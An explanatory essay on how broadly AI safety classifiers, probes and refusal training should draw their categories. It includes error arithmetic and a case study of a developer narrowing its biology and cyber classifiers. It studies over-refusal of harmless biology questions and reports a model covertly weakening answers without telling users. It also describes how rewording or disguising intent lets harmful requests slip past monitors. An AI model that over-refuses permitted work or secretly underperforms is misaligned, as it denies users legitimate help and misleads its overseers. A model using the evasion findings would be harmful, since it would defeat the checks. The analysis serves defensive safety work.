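# Choosing the Level of Abstraction for Safety Monitors and Refusal Categories

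## What a safety category is and where its level is set

A safety category is a class of requests or outputs that an AI system's safeguards treat alike. Companies that build large language models don't want them to help with everything, but they can't rule on each request in advance, so they sort requests into categories and decide how to handle each one. A category can be as broad as "biology" or as narrow as a single step of one harmful procedure. Its breadth affects which users are refused and which harmful requests or outputs the safeguards miss.

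Biology is a convenient example of nested topics. It includes virology, the study of viruses, which in turn includes work on the few viruses dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 expert-written test prompts, sorts biology by risk instead. Its narrowest tier covers the highest-risk pathogen topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users. A middle tier covers dual-use research, which has both legitimate and harmful purposes and which a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The broad remainder is harmless biology, where a model should always answer. This includes general or commonly known facts about risky subjects, so even a question about the most dangerous viruses can deserve an answer, and topic matches risk only roughly.

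### Three ways to stop a request

A content classifier is a separate model that reads the text of a request or an answer and labels it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier from the company Astroware AI, reads the user's prompt before the main model receives it and returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, a policy category and a confidence score. It does not block requests itself; the surrounding application determines whether to refuse the request, log it, or pass it to a larger model or a human reviewer. Other classifiers also read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic that checks the answer alongside the question while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer before it is finished. Because a classifier is separate from the model it protects, a developer can change one without retraining the other.

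An activation monitor reads something the user never sees. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, its activations. The simplest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the linear version, which comes down to one line:

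score = σ((w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of the request, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation, because the model has already computed its activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a developer has to fit the probe to each model's activations. Google has put such probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

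Refusal training changes the model itself. In its simplest form, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own. Unlike a flag, a trained model can also answer in part. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from training models to either comply fully or refuse to a scheme that scores the answer. The reward during training is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a clearly unsafe answer receives no reward, while a general overview without the dangerous detail can receive a substantial one.

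Developers rarely rely on training alone. Kramár and colleagues add monitors because, they say, current training is not robust enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor for dangerous-pathogen work sees 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

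| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same monitor would flag 8 of them along with about 100 harmless requests, and its precision would fall to about 7%.

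Over-refusal means declining or blocking a request that deserved an answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer's question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. A false positive is an error by the monitor, and it doesn't always lead to over-refusal. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more careful classifier, yet the whole system flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic, so nearly all the requests that set off the probe would have gone through. Over-refusal can also occur without a false positive, because a model with refusal training can turn down a harmless question that no monitor flagged.

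The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. If the written policy blocks all of virology, a classifier that stops a student's virology homework has done what its developer asked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, and virology remains in scope for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, so blocking the homework would not count as one. A measure of over-refusal needs to include all flags on harmless requests, even those the policy covers, because otherwise it misses the harmless requests that a broad category blocks.

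### Scope, granularity and threshold

People who call a safety system "coarse" or "fine" may have any of three things in mind.

Scope is how much content a category covers. Virology, for example, has a larger scope than dangerous-pathogen work. Granularity is how finely a developer divides a given scope. A developer can cover virology with one label or thirty, and the same requests fall inside either way. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides the same scope at four levels of granularity. It groups 2,940 subcategories into 490 categories, then into 75 labels that the model can produce, and finally into a single safe-or-unsafe verdict. Whether dividing a category improves detection depends partly on false alarms, because each extra label can add more.

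The threshold is the score above which a monitor flags a request. It is separate from the category's scope, but the two are easy to confuse because lowering the threshold can look like widening the category. For example, a pathogen monitor with a lower threshold will probably start to flag ordinary virology. However, the added flags depend on score rather than subject, so the monitor might flag a harmless question with alarming vocabulary and still miss a dangerous one that is calmly worded. A developer who narrows a category from virology to dangerous pathogens and raises the threshold in the same week will not know which change reduced the complaints.

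Researchers deal with this by setting each monitor's threshold on the same pool of traffic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Without a common reference like this, a monitor can look better at catching harm just because it flags more of everything.

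### Four places where the level is set

A developer sets a category's level in four places, and the levels can differ. The first is the written policy, which defines what the category includes and excludes. The second is the training data, because a classifier learns from examples and may never be given the policy. The third is the label the monitor reports when it runs, and the fourth is the action that follows.

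A developer's policy might cover only dangerous-pathogen work. Harmful examples are scarce, so the team fills out the training set with general virology questions marked as harmful. The monitor reports only the label "biology", and the application refuses every request that gets it. A student refused help with virology homework will blame the policy, even though it doesn't mention homework. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) describes a real-world version of this mismatch between policy and training data for activation monitors. A developer who wants to stop racist content trains a detector on a general hate-speech dataset, and the detector then flags harmless discussion of ethnic cultures.

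The mismatch can also be deliberate. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses its thousands of subcategories as construction labels, which serve to generate and count training examples, and reports a much coarser runtime label to the application. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. A designer can want that much detail in the data and still have little use for it in a yes-or-no decision. Refusal training usually provides no runtime label to inspect. A reasoning model may mention a policy while it works through a request, but its final output is an answer or a refusal, and an outsider has to infer the category from many such outputs.

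A safety category can trigger actions other than blocking. Claude Fable 5 hands flagged biology questions to a less capable model, and the rules of Rozenfeld and colleagues can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or adjust its activations. The action can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that covers a wider range of dual-use requests, which the company can switch on in high-risk settings. A complaint that the model's biology category is "too broad" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which boundary was in force.

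### The claim under test

Broad categories are usually said to cause over-refusal, and narrow ones to miss paraphrases. Rozenfeld and colleagues state that misuse datasets tend to cover generic topics and that detectors trained on them often produce many false positives. Yuan and colleagues give "never answer virology requests" as their example of an overly conservative policy. The claim about narrow categories is intuitive, since a category built from a handful of examples may follow their wording too closely and miss a request with the same aim in different words.

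One could test whether breadth causes over-refusal by training two monitors that differ only in scope, one for virology and one for dangerous-pathogen work. The thresholds would be set so that both monitors catch the same share of dangerous-pathogen requests, and one would then count how many harmless biology questions each flags. If breadth is the cause, the virology monitor should raise more false alarms, and they should be spread across ordinary virology. It would count against the claim if both monitors flagged equally many harmless questions, or if the false alarms clustered around particular words.

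*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a serious rival explanation of that second kind. The researchers removed the harm from harmful training requests and kept the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. An "uncensored" version of the Llama 3 model refused under 4% of these cleaned requests before refusal training and 71% afterwards, even though the training mix included harmless examples. The model had learned to refuse harmless phrasing along with the harm, and narrowing the category would not obviously have prevented that.

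Results from deployed models also count against the simplest version of the claim. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, and even the one that refused most answered 75% of the harmless questions. The wrongly refused questions mostly bordered on dangerous subjects, rather than being plainly benign biology. During the study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous and dual-use prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones. These results look more like a misplaced category boundary than a blanket ban. They aren't a controlled test of the claim, though, because nobody outside the companies knows what each safeguard was meant to cover.

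A test of the part of the claim about paraphrases has to hold the user's intent fixed and vary only the wording. Both monitors should have the same false positive rate, and the test requests must fall within the scope of both. If the claim is right, rewording will lower the narrow monitor's recall more than the broad one's. If recall falls equally for both, narrowness is not the cause of the drop.

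Karne's study follows much of this design. He took 647 harmful requests and had each one written at three levels of explicitness, meaning how openly the request states its aim. With thresholds fixed, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the indirect ones, while Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%. Both are general-purpose classifiers that cover many kinds of harm, so breadth doesn't make a classifier immune to rewording. But Karne didn't test a narrow monitor, so the study can't show whether narrow categories are more vulnerable to rewording. Refusal training has a similar weakness. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports models that flip their behaviour under minor paraphrases, and Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model answering one wording of a question and refusing another that asks for the same information.

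This test should exclude questions that fall outside the monitor's scope. A monitor for work on one named virus will let through a question about a close relative of that virus, however the user phrases it, because its category doesn't include the relative. Counting that as a missed paraphrase would make narrow categories look worse than they are, and would lead the developer to collect new wordings when the category needs to be widened.

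## When splitting a category helps: the arithmetic

A developer who splits "biology" into virology and health questions gains something only by treating the two parts differently. Whether to do so depends on how likely harm is in each part and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful. Blocking the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false block. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so the expected cost of answering is p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

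p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule, which also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. In the simpler version, the threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false block. If a miss is as bad as 500 false blocks, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the developer should block a request even if it is 99.7% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

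The ratio is a judgment. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies the same rule to a filter that screens documents for planted material before a language model uses them. The paper leaves the ratio to whoever governs the deployment and illustrates it with values from 1 to 20. Those values put the threshold between 50% and about 5%, far above the 0.2% in the example here.

The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 20% of the requests scored 0.2 turn out to be harmful. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety classifiers, finds no clear evidence that scores derived from models such as Llama Guard are calibrated. Scores may be poorly calibrated partly because developers train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic contains. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, 35% of the training records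 are harmful. Elkan gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the share of harmful cases changes. If a classifier gave perfect probabilities on that training mix and was then used on traffic in which 0.1% of requests were harmful, a score of about 0.52 would mean a 0.2% chance of harm.

A developer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can still use them if they rank requests correctly. The developer can try different cut-offs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as Ling and Sheng (2008) describe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

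### Virology and health questions

Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology requests, and a miss does as much harm as 500 false blocks. The figures are invented, and the unit of harm is one false block.

| | Requests | Harmful | Chance of harm | Cost of answering all | Cost of blocking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 4,500 | 991 |
| Health questions | 9,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 500 | 8,999 |
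| All biology | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 9,990 |

With a single biology category, the chance of harm is below the 0.2% threshold, so the developer should answer everything, for a total loss of 5,000. After a perfect split into virology and health questions, only virology is above the threshold. Blocking only virology gives a loss of 991 + 500 = 1,491, which is 3,509 less.

If the rates are known, a split can't raise the expected loss, because the developer could still treat both parts as before. Elkan makes this point about decision trees, which sort cases by repeated splitting, and adds that a split doesn't reduce the loss when the best decision for every part is the same as for the whole. That would happen here if a miss were only as bad as 50 false blocks. The threshold would rise to about 2%, and the developer would answer both groups. If a miss were as bad as 10,000 false blocks,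 the developer would block both. This split helps only when a miss is as bad as between about 110 and 8,999 false blocks. It reduces the loss most, by the equivalent of about 8,000 false blocks, when a miss is as bad as 999, because answering all biology and blocking all of it are then equally bad. So the best categories to split are those where the developer can't decide what to do with the whole.

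Two parts of a category can also need different actions when harm is equally likely in both. If a miss in one part could contribute to an epidemic and a miss in the other could injure one person, c_FN differs, and so does the threshold.

All of this assumes that the monitor can tell virology from health questions. Suppose instead that it puts a share m of each group into the other category, and that harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to go astray. The total cost is then

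991(1 − m) + 4,500m + 500(1 − m) + 8,999m = 1,491 + 12,008m

The terms are, in order, harmless virology that the monitor still blocks, harmful virology that it now lets through, harmful health questions that it still lets through, and harmless health questions that it now blocks. At m = 0.1 the total loss is about 2,692, well below the 5,000 without the split. At about m = 0.29 it reaches 5,000, and the split no longer helps. By then so many health questions carry the virology label that the chance of harm under that label has fallen to 0.2%, which is too low to justify blocking.

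Each percentage point of health questions that the monitor labels as virology adds about 85 to the loss, while each point of virology questions that it labels as health adds about 35. The first figure is higher mainly because there are nine times as many health questions.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the monitor misclassifies harmful requests no more often than harmless ones. People with harmful aims have a reason to disguise them. If seven of the nine harmful virology requests passed as health questions and the monitor sorted everything else correctly, the cost would be 4,991. Those seven errors in 10,000 requests would wipe out nearly the whole saving, yet overall accuracy would still be 99.93%.

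### False alarms from many detectors

Real taxonomies have many more than two categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of what models refuse, divides potential risks into 44. Suppose a developer builds one detector for each, blocks any request that sets off at least one, and gives each detector a false positive rate of 1%. If the detectors' false alarms are independent, a harmless request has a 0.99⁴⁴, or about 64%, chance of passing all 44, so the system blocks about 36% of harmless requests. To keep the total at 1%, the developer would have to lower each detector's false positive rate to 1 − 0.99^(1/44), or about 0.023%.

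Thresholds that strict lower recall. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve centred three standard deviations higher. The detector catches 75% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, but only 31% at 0.023%. To get back to 75%, the gap between the curves' centres would have to grow from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations. A narrow category may well be easier to recognise than a broad one, but under these assumptions it would have to be much easier for 44 detectors to do better than one.

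False alarms can add up across labels when each label has its own threshold. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier where this can happen, because each of its seven categories has a separate threshold. The construction labels of *HaloGuard 1.0* have no thresholds, so having many of them doesn't by itself add false alarms.

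False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a harmless question with alarming vocabulary can set off several detectors at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the general limits. The combined false positive rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of all the rates. For the 44 detectors, it is 1% if they all fire on the same harmless requests and 44% if no two ever do. A cautious developer can divide the permitted total by the number of detectors, which keeps the combined rate within 1% however the false alarms overlap. This allows each detector a rate of about 0.023%, almost the same as when independence is assumed.

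When detectors make the same mistakes, their combined false positive rate is lower, but each detector also adds less to the others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this overlap in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Across ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper calculates the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Detectors bought from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

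It would be tempting to put that effective number into the false-alarm formula, but the average correlation doesn't determine the answer. Take the same 44 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and two invented patterns of overlap:

- All the false alarms fall on the 10% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and each detector independently flags a tenth of those. Together the detectors flag 9.9% of harmless traffic.
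- All 44 fire together on about 0.09% of harmless requests and independently on the rest. Together they flag about 33%.

The correlation between any two detectors is about 0.09 in both cases. Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that their effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which models the tests a company might require an AI model to pass before release, reaches a similar conclusion about summarising those tests with one effective number. A developer is better off running all the detectors on one pool of harmless traffic, counting the requests that set off at least one, and adjusting the thresholds together.

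### Thin data

Splitting also leaves less evidence about each category. Suppose the developer then splits virology into ten topics of equal size, and the true chance of harm is 0.9% in every one. The right decision is still to block them all. But the developer has only 100 requests from each topic to judge by, and the chance that none of a topic's 100 requests is harmful is 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. About four of the ten topics will therefore look harmless by chance. If the developer starts answering those four, the expected loss for each will be 450 per 100 requests instead of 99. Together, the four mistakes add about 1,400 to the expected loss, which is 40% of the reduction from separating virology from health questions.

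The ten-way split will look like an improvement in the developer's own sample. Elkan's result that splitting can't raise the expected cost applies to the rates in the data used for the split, which may be wrong for the next batch of traffic. Elkan therefore recommends smoothing, which makes rates from small groups less extreme. The developer could start every topic at the overall virology rate and adjust each topic's rate only as evidence builds up.

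A shortage of examples also affects training. Ling and Sheng distinguish shortage from imbalance, where harmful examples are a small share of the data. A developer can correct imbalance by giving the harmful examples more weight, but if there are only a dozen, extra weight doesn't provide new ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged the 12 hazards in a public standard into seven categories, partly because some hazards, including weapons, had too little public data to support a category. They kept self-harm separate because its signals didn't combine well with any other hazard, and accepted that it would have limited training data. *SHARD* (2026) trained a classifier to sort prompts into five harm categories. It scored lowest on privacy and property, with an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.857 against 0.945 for the best category. The researchers suspect that fewer training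 examples were the reason.

Adding training examples is an alternative to merging categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a target number of synthetic examples for each subcategory and repeats examples where there are too few. A classifier can also apply what it learns from one category to related ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four of 16 risk topics from the training data and reports that the classifier still generalised to them.

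Fine labels can help even when data are scarce, provided that the final decision stays coarse. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to sort images into two broad classes. Some networks learned the two classes directly, while others learned eight narrower ones, whose probabilities the researchers then added up within each broad class. The narrow labels tended to work better than the broad ones when there was little data relative to the size of the network, and worse when there was more. They helped least when they drew distinctions irrelevant to the final task, as when a network that has to separate animals from vehicles must also learn to separate cats from dogs. By analogy, labels that separate dangerous laboratory methods from routine ones should help a biology monitor more than labels that separate one virus family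 from another. That is a guess, though, because the study tested small image networks and not models that read text.

### Failures that an average hides

Leaving a category whole also has a risk, because a good average score can hide a subgroup that the monitor handles badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem and examined a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures in X-rays. When a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, it emerged that the model had caught only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up about 6% of the total (38 of 643) but roughly a third of the misses.

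The paper's second example is more worrying. A model for detecting collapsed lungs had an overall AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a chest drain, which is the treatment. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain visible and 0.77 for untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

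A safety monitor could fail in much the same way. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful virology requests could be catching 99% of the crude ones, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and only 59% of the remaining tenth, which come from people with real laboratory skill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link such gaps to rare subclasses, unreliable labels, subtle distinguishing features and misleading cues such as the drain. Open statements of harmful intent could be a similar cue for a monitor trained mostly on blunt requests, which is one reason to measure the effect of rewording separately.

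Finding the weak subclass is difficult because nobody has labelled it. Experts can list the subclasses in advance, but they will miss any they didn't think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. Alternatively, an algorithm can group similar cases and look for groups with high error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the lung images, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error group and 84% of a low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method found no useful separation.

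More recent work supports looking beyond the available labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), also on medical imaging, notes that important failures don't always match the information developers have recorded. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that age and sex often miss the main causes of failure, and searches the data for subgroups instead. For a safety monitor, the written taxonomy plays the role of age and sex. A developer who reports recall for every listed subcategory could still overlook a failure that occurs across all of them, such as on requests in one language or from one profession.

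If the hidden weakness is in a subclass the developer would block anyway, the remedy is to add more training examples of that subclass and report its test results separately. Giving the subclass its own runtime category and threshold would add false alarms, so it is worth doing only if the subclass needs a different action.

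## Deciding what to block: the biology and cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it treated biology as a single category. A classifier flagged almost every question about biology or chemistry, and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Two months later Anthropic narrowed the category. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer redrawing a safety category in a working product, although most of the documentation is Anthropic's own.

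### Why Anthropic started with nearly all of biology

Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked only a small selection of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become much better at real scientific work.

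Its example was the design of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use for delivery. One step is to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, did this better than specialist protein software, even though Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. A gene therapy company needs that skill, and so would someone designing a dangerous virus. A request for this kind of help needn't mention weapons, so it could fall outside the scope of a category built around weapons, however it was worded.

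Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all of biology let everyone else use Fable 5 in the meantime. The company expected to block many harmless questions and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Biologists were little worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway.

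Fallback means passing a flagged request to a weaker model. The user then loses less when a harmless request is blocked, so blocking is justified at a lower chance of harm. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and still gets an answer. Other software reaches the model through an interface called the API, where, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a flag led to an outright refusal unless the developer had switched fallback on. The difference between refusal and fallback can be large. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on two benchmarks, one of computer use and one of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

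The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user can therefore set one off without raising the subject, for example by asking for a summary of a folder that contains a document they haven't opened, which the biology classifier then flags.

### Complaints about the launch

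At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes users who never ask about biology. If one session in 50 concerned biology and all of those fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the average. The overall rate could therefore be below 5% even if biology students could hardly use Fable 5 at all.

Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, wrote on launch day that the safeguards triggered so often that the API needed new ways to handle it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the biology and cyber filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but said Anthropic was entitled to use them. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

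The loudest complaints were about a separate restriction on requests about building frontier AI systems. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

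A category covering 0.03% of traffic seems to have caused more anger than one covering nearly all of biology. However, the people Goldman quotes work mostly on AI or AI policy, so their reaction is weak evidence of how biologists felt. Visible blocks also have a practical advantage. A user who sees a fallback can report it as a mistake, and Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow its safeguards, but users are much less likely to report a restriction they can't see.

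### The August revision

Anthropic announced the narrower biology classifier on August 7. By Anthropic's account, the company first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and what to allow, to exempt harmless uses in detail. It asked a range of experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then developed new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

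Starting with the rules makes the training data more likely to match the policy. Raising the threshold alone might not have unblocked the questions Anthropic most wanted to allow.

The result closely resembles the split between virology and health questions in the worked example above. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school or university biology, and it gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

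The company keeps those subjects together because helpful and harmful work often involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier given only that part of the project could easily misclassify it as work on a poison.

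In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it described the result as 85% fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different quantity. If the 85% applies only to the harmless elementary questions, total biology fallbacks probably fell by less, because researchers' questions still fall back.

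Neither version shows how many dangerous requests now get through. The August announcement gives no miss rate and says only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on the content it should catch. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 biology requests to the weaker model, ten of them dangerous, and the new one sends 1,500. The fall is 85% whether those 1,500 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. If they include only five, the new classifier lets through about 8,500 more harmless requests and five more dangerous ones. That is a good trade only if missing a dangerous request is less than about 1,700 times as bad as sending a harmless one to the weaker model. Anthropic calls the possible harm catastrophic, so it would presumably put the ratio higher.

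Redrawing the category removed most of the fallbacks, which is good evidence that the broad category caused a lot of over-refusal. It doesn't show whether the narrower category misses more of what should be blocked.

Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. But virology is still in scope, so a student's virology homework request that falls back doesn't count as a false positive. The student may also be charged for it, because Anthropic bills for requests that the biology classifier blocks before an answer begins. Anthropic says this billing is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

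### The safety margin

Anthropic still deliberately lets some harmless questions fall back. The classifier blocks a safety margin, a band of content that is very likely harmless, to reduce the chance of missing harmful content. Anthropic's diagram runs from clearly harmless content, through the margin, to dual-use and then clearly harmful content. At launch, the blocking boundary was far towards the harmless end. In August it moved closer to the dual-use content.

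A margin is useful because classifiers make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that harmless requests score 1 on average and dual-use requests score 5, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the classifier blocks everything above 3, it misses about 2.3% of dual-use requests and blocks about 2.3% of harmless ones. Adding a margin by lowering the cut-off to 2 reduces the misses to about 0.1%, but the classifier then blocks about 16% of harmless requests.

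A developer who starts with the cut-off at 2 can reduce false blocks in two ways:

- Moving the cut-off back up to 3 reduces them from 16% to 2.3%, a fall of about 86%, but makes misses 17 times as common.
- Retraining the classifier until harmless requests score 0 on average, and leaving the cut-off at 2, gives the same 86% fall with no increase in misses.

Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones and that the boundary moved as a result. That sounds more like retraining than a simple change of cut-off, but without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

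### Four groups of cyber requests

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four groups of requests, a finer division than it used for biology. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability, and a penetration test is an attack on a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
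|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
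| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits an activity mainly when it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Ransomware is an easy case. Techniques for evading security software are harder to classify, because defenders regularly test their own systems with them. Anthropic prohibits them anyway, on the grounds that they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. So the severity of the harm can override the comparison between attackers and defenders.

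Another test is what the model adds to the tools people already have, which is why vulnerability finding appears in two groups. Anthropic thinks it is better for Fable 5 to help find and fix flaws that many widely available models could find, but it wants to keep attackers from using Fable 5 to find flaws that only Fable 5 could.

The rule makes sense but is hard to apply to a request. When someone asks a model to check a program for flaws, neither the user nor a classifier can predict what the model will find. The boundary also moves even when requests stay the same, because a search that only Fable 5 could manage in July may be routine for several models by December. A developer using this test has to keep comparing its model with other companies' models and updating the category.

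The low-risk group overlaps considerably with the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also extended into the benign group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the cyber classifier it introduced on July 1 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

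### Source code and binaries

Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, has a boundary that is easier for a classifier to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that its cyber classifiers block the same kinds of requests as Fable 5's, except that users may ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifiers still block requests to look for them in binaries, the compiled files that computers run.

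This line depends on the method, but it is also a rough guide to who is asking. A company checking its own software has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. The guide is imperfect because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software, and an honest researcher testing a commercial product may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that it will block some innocent binary scans, but it does not treat all work on binaries as suspect. The benign group includes taking malware apart, which often means studying a compiled program.

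Opus 5's abilities also make the line easier to defend. In an Anthropic test on open-source software, it made some progress on 79.4% of targets, close to Mythos 5's 80%. But it built a complete exploit for only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* therefore presents the model as good at finding flaws but substantially weaker at turning them into attacks. The model's classifiers still block exploit generation.

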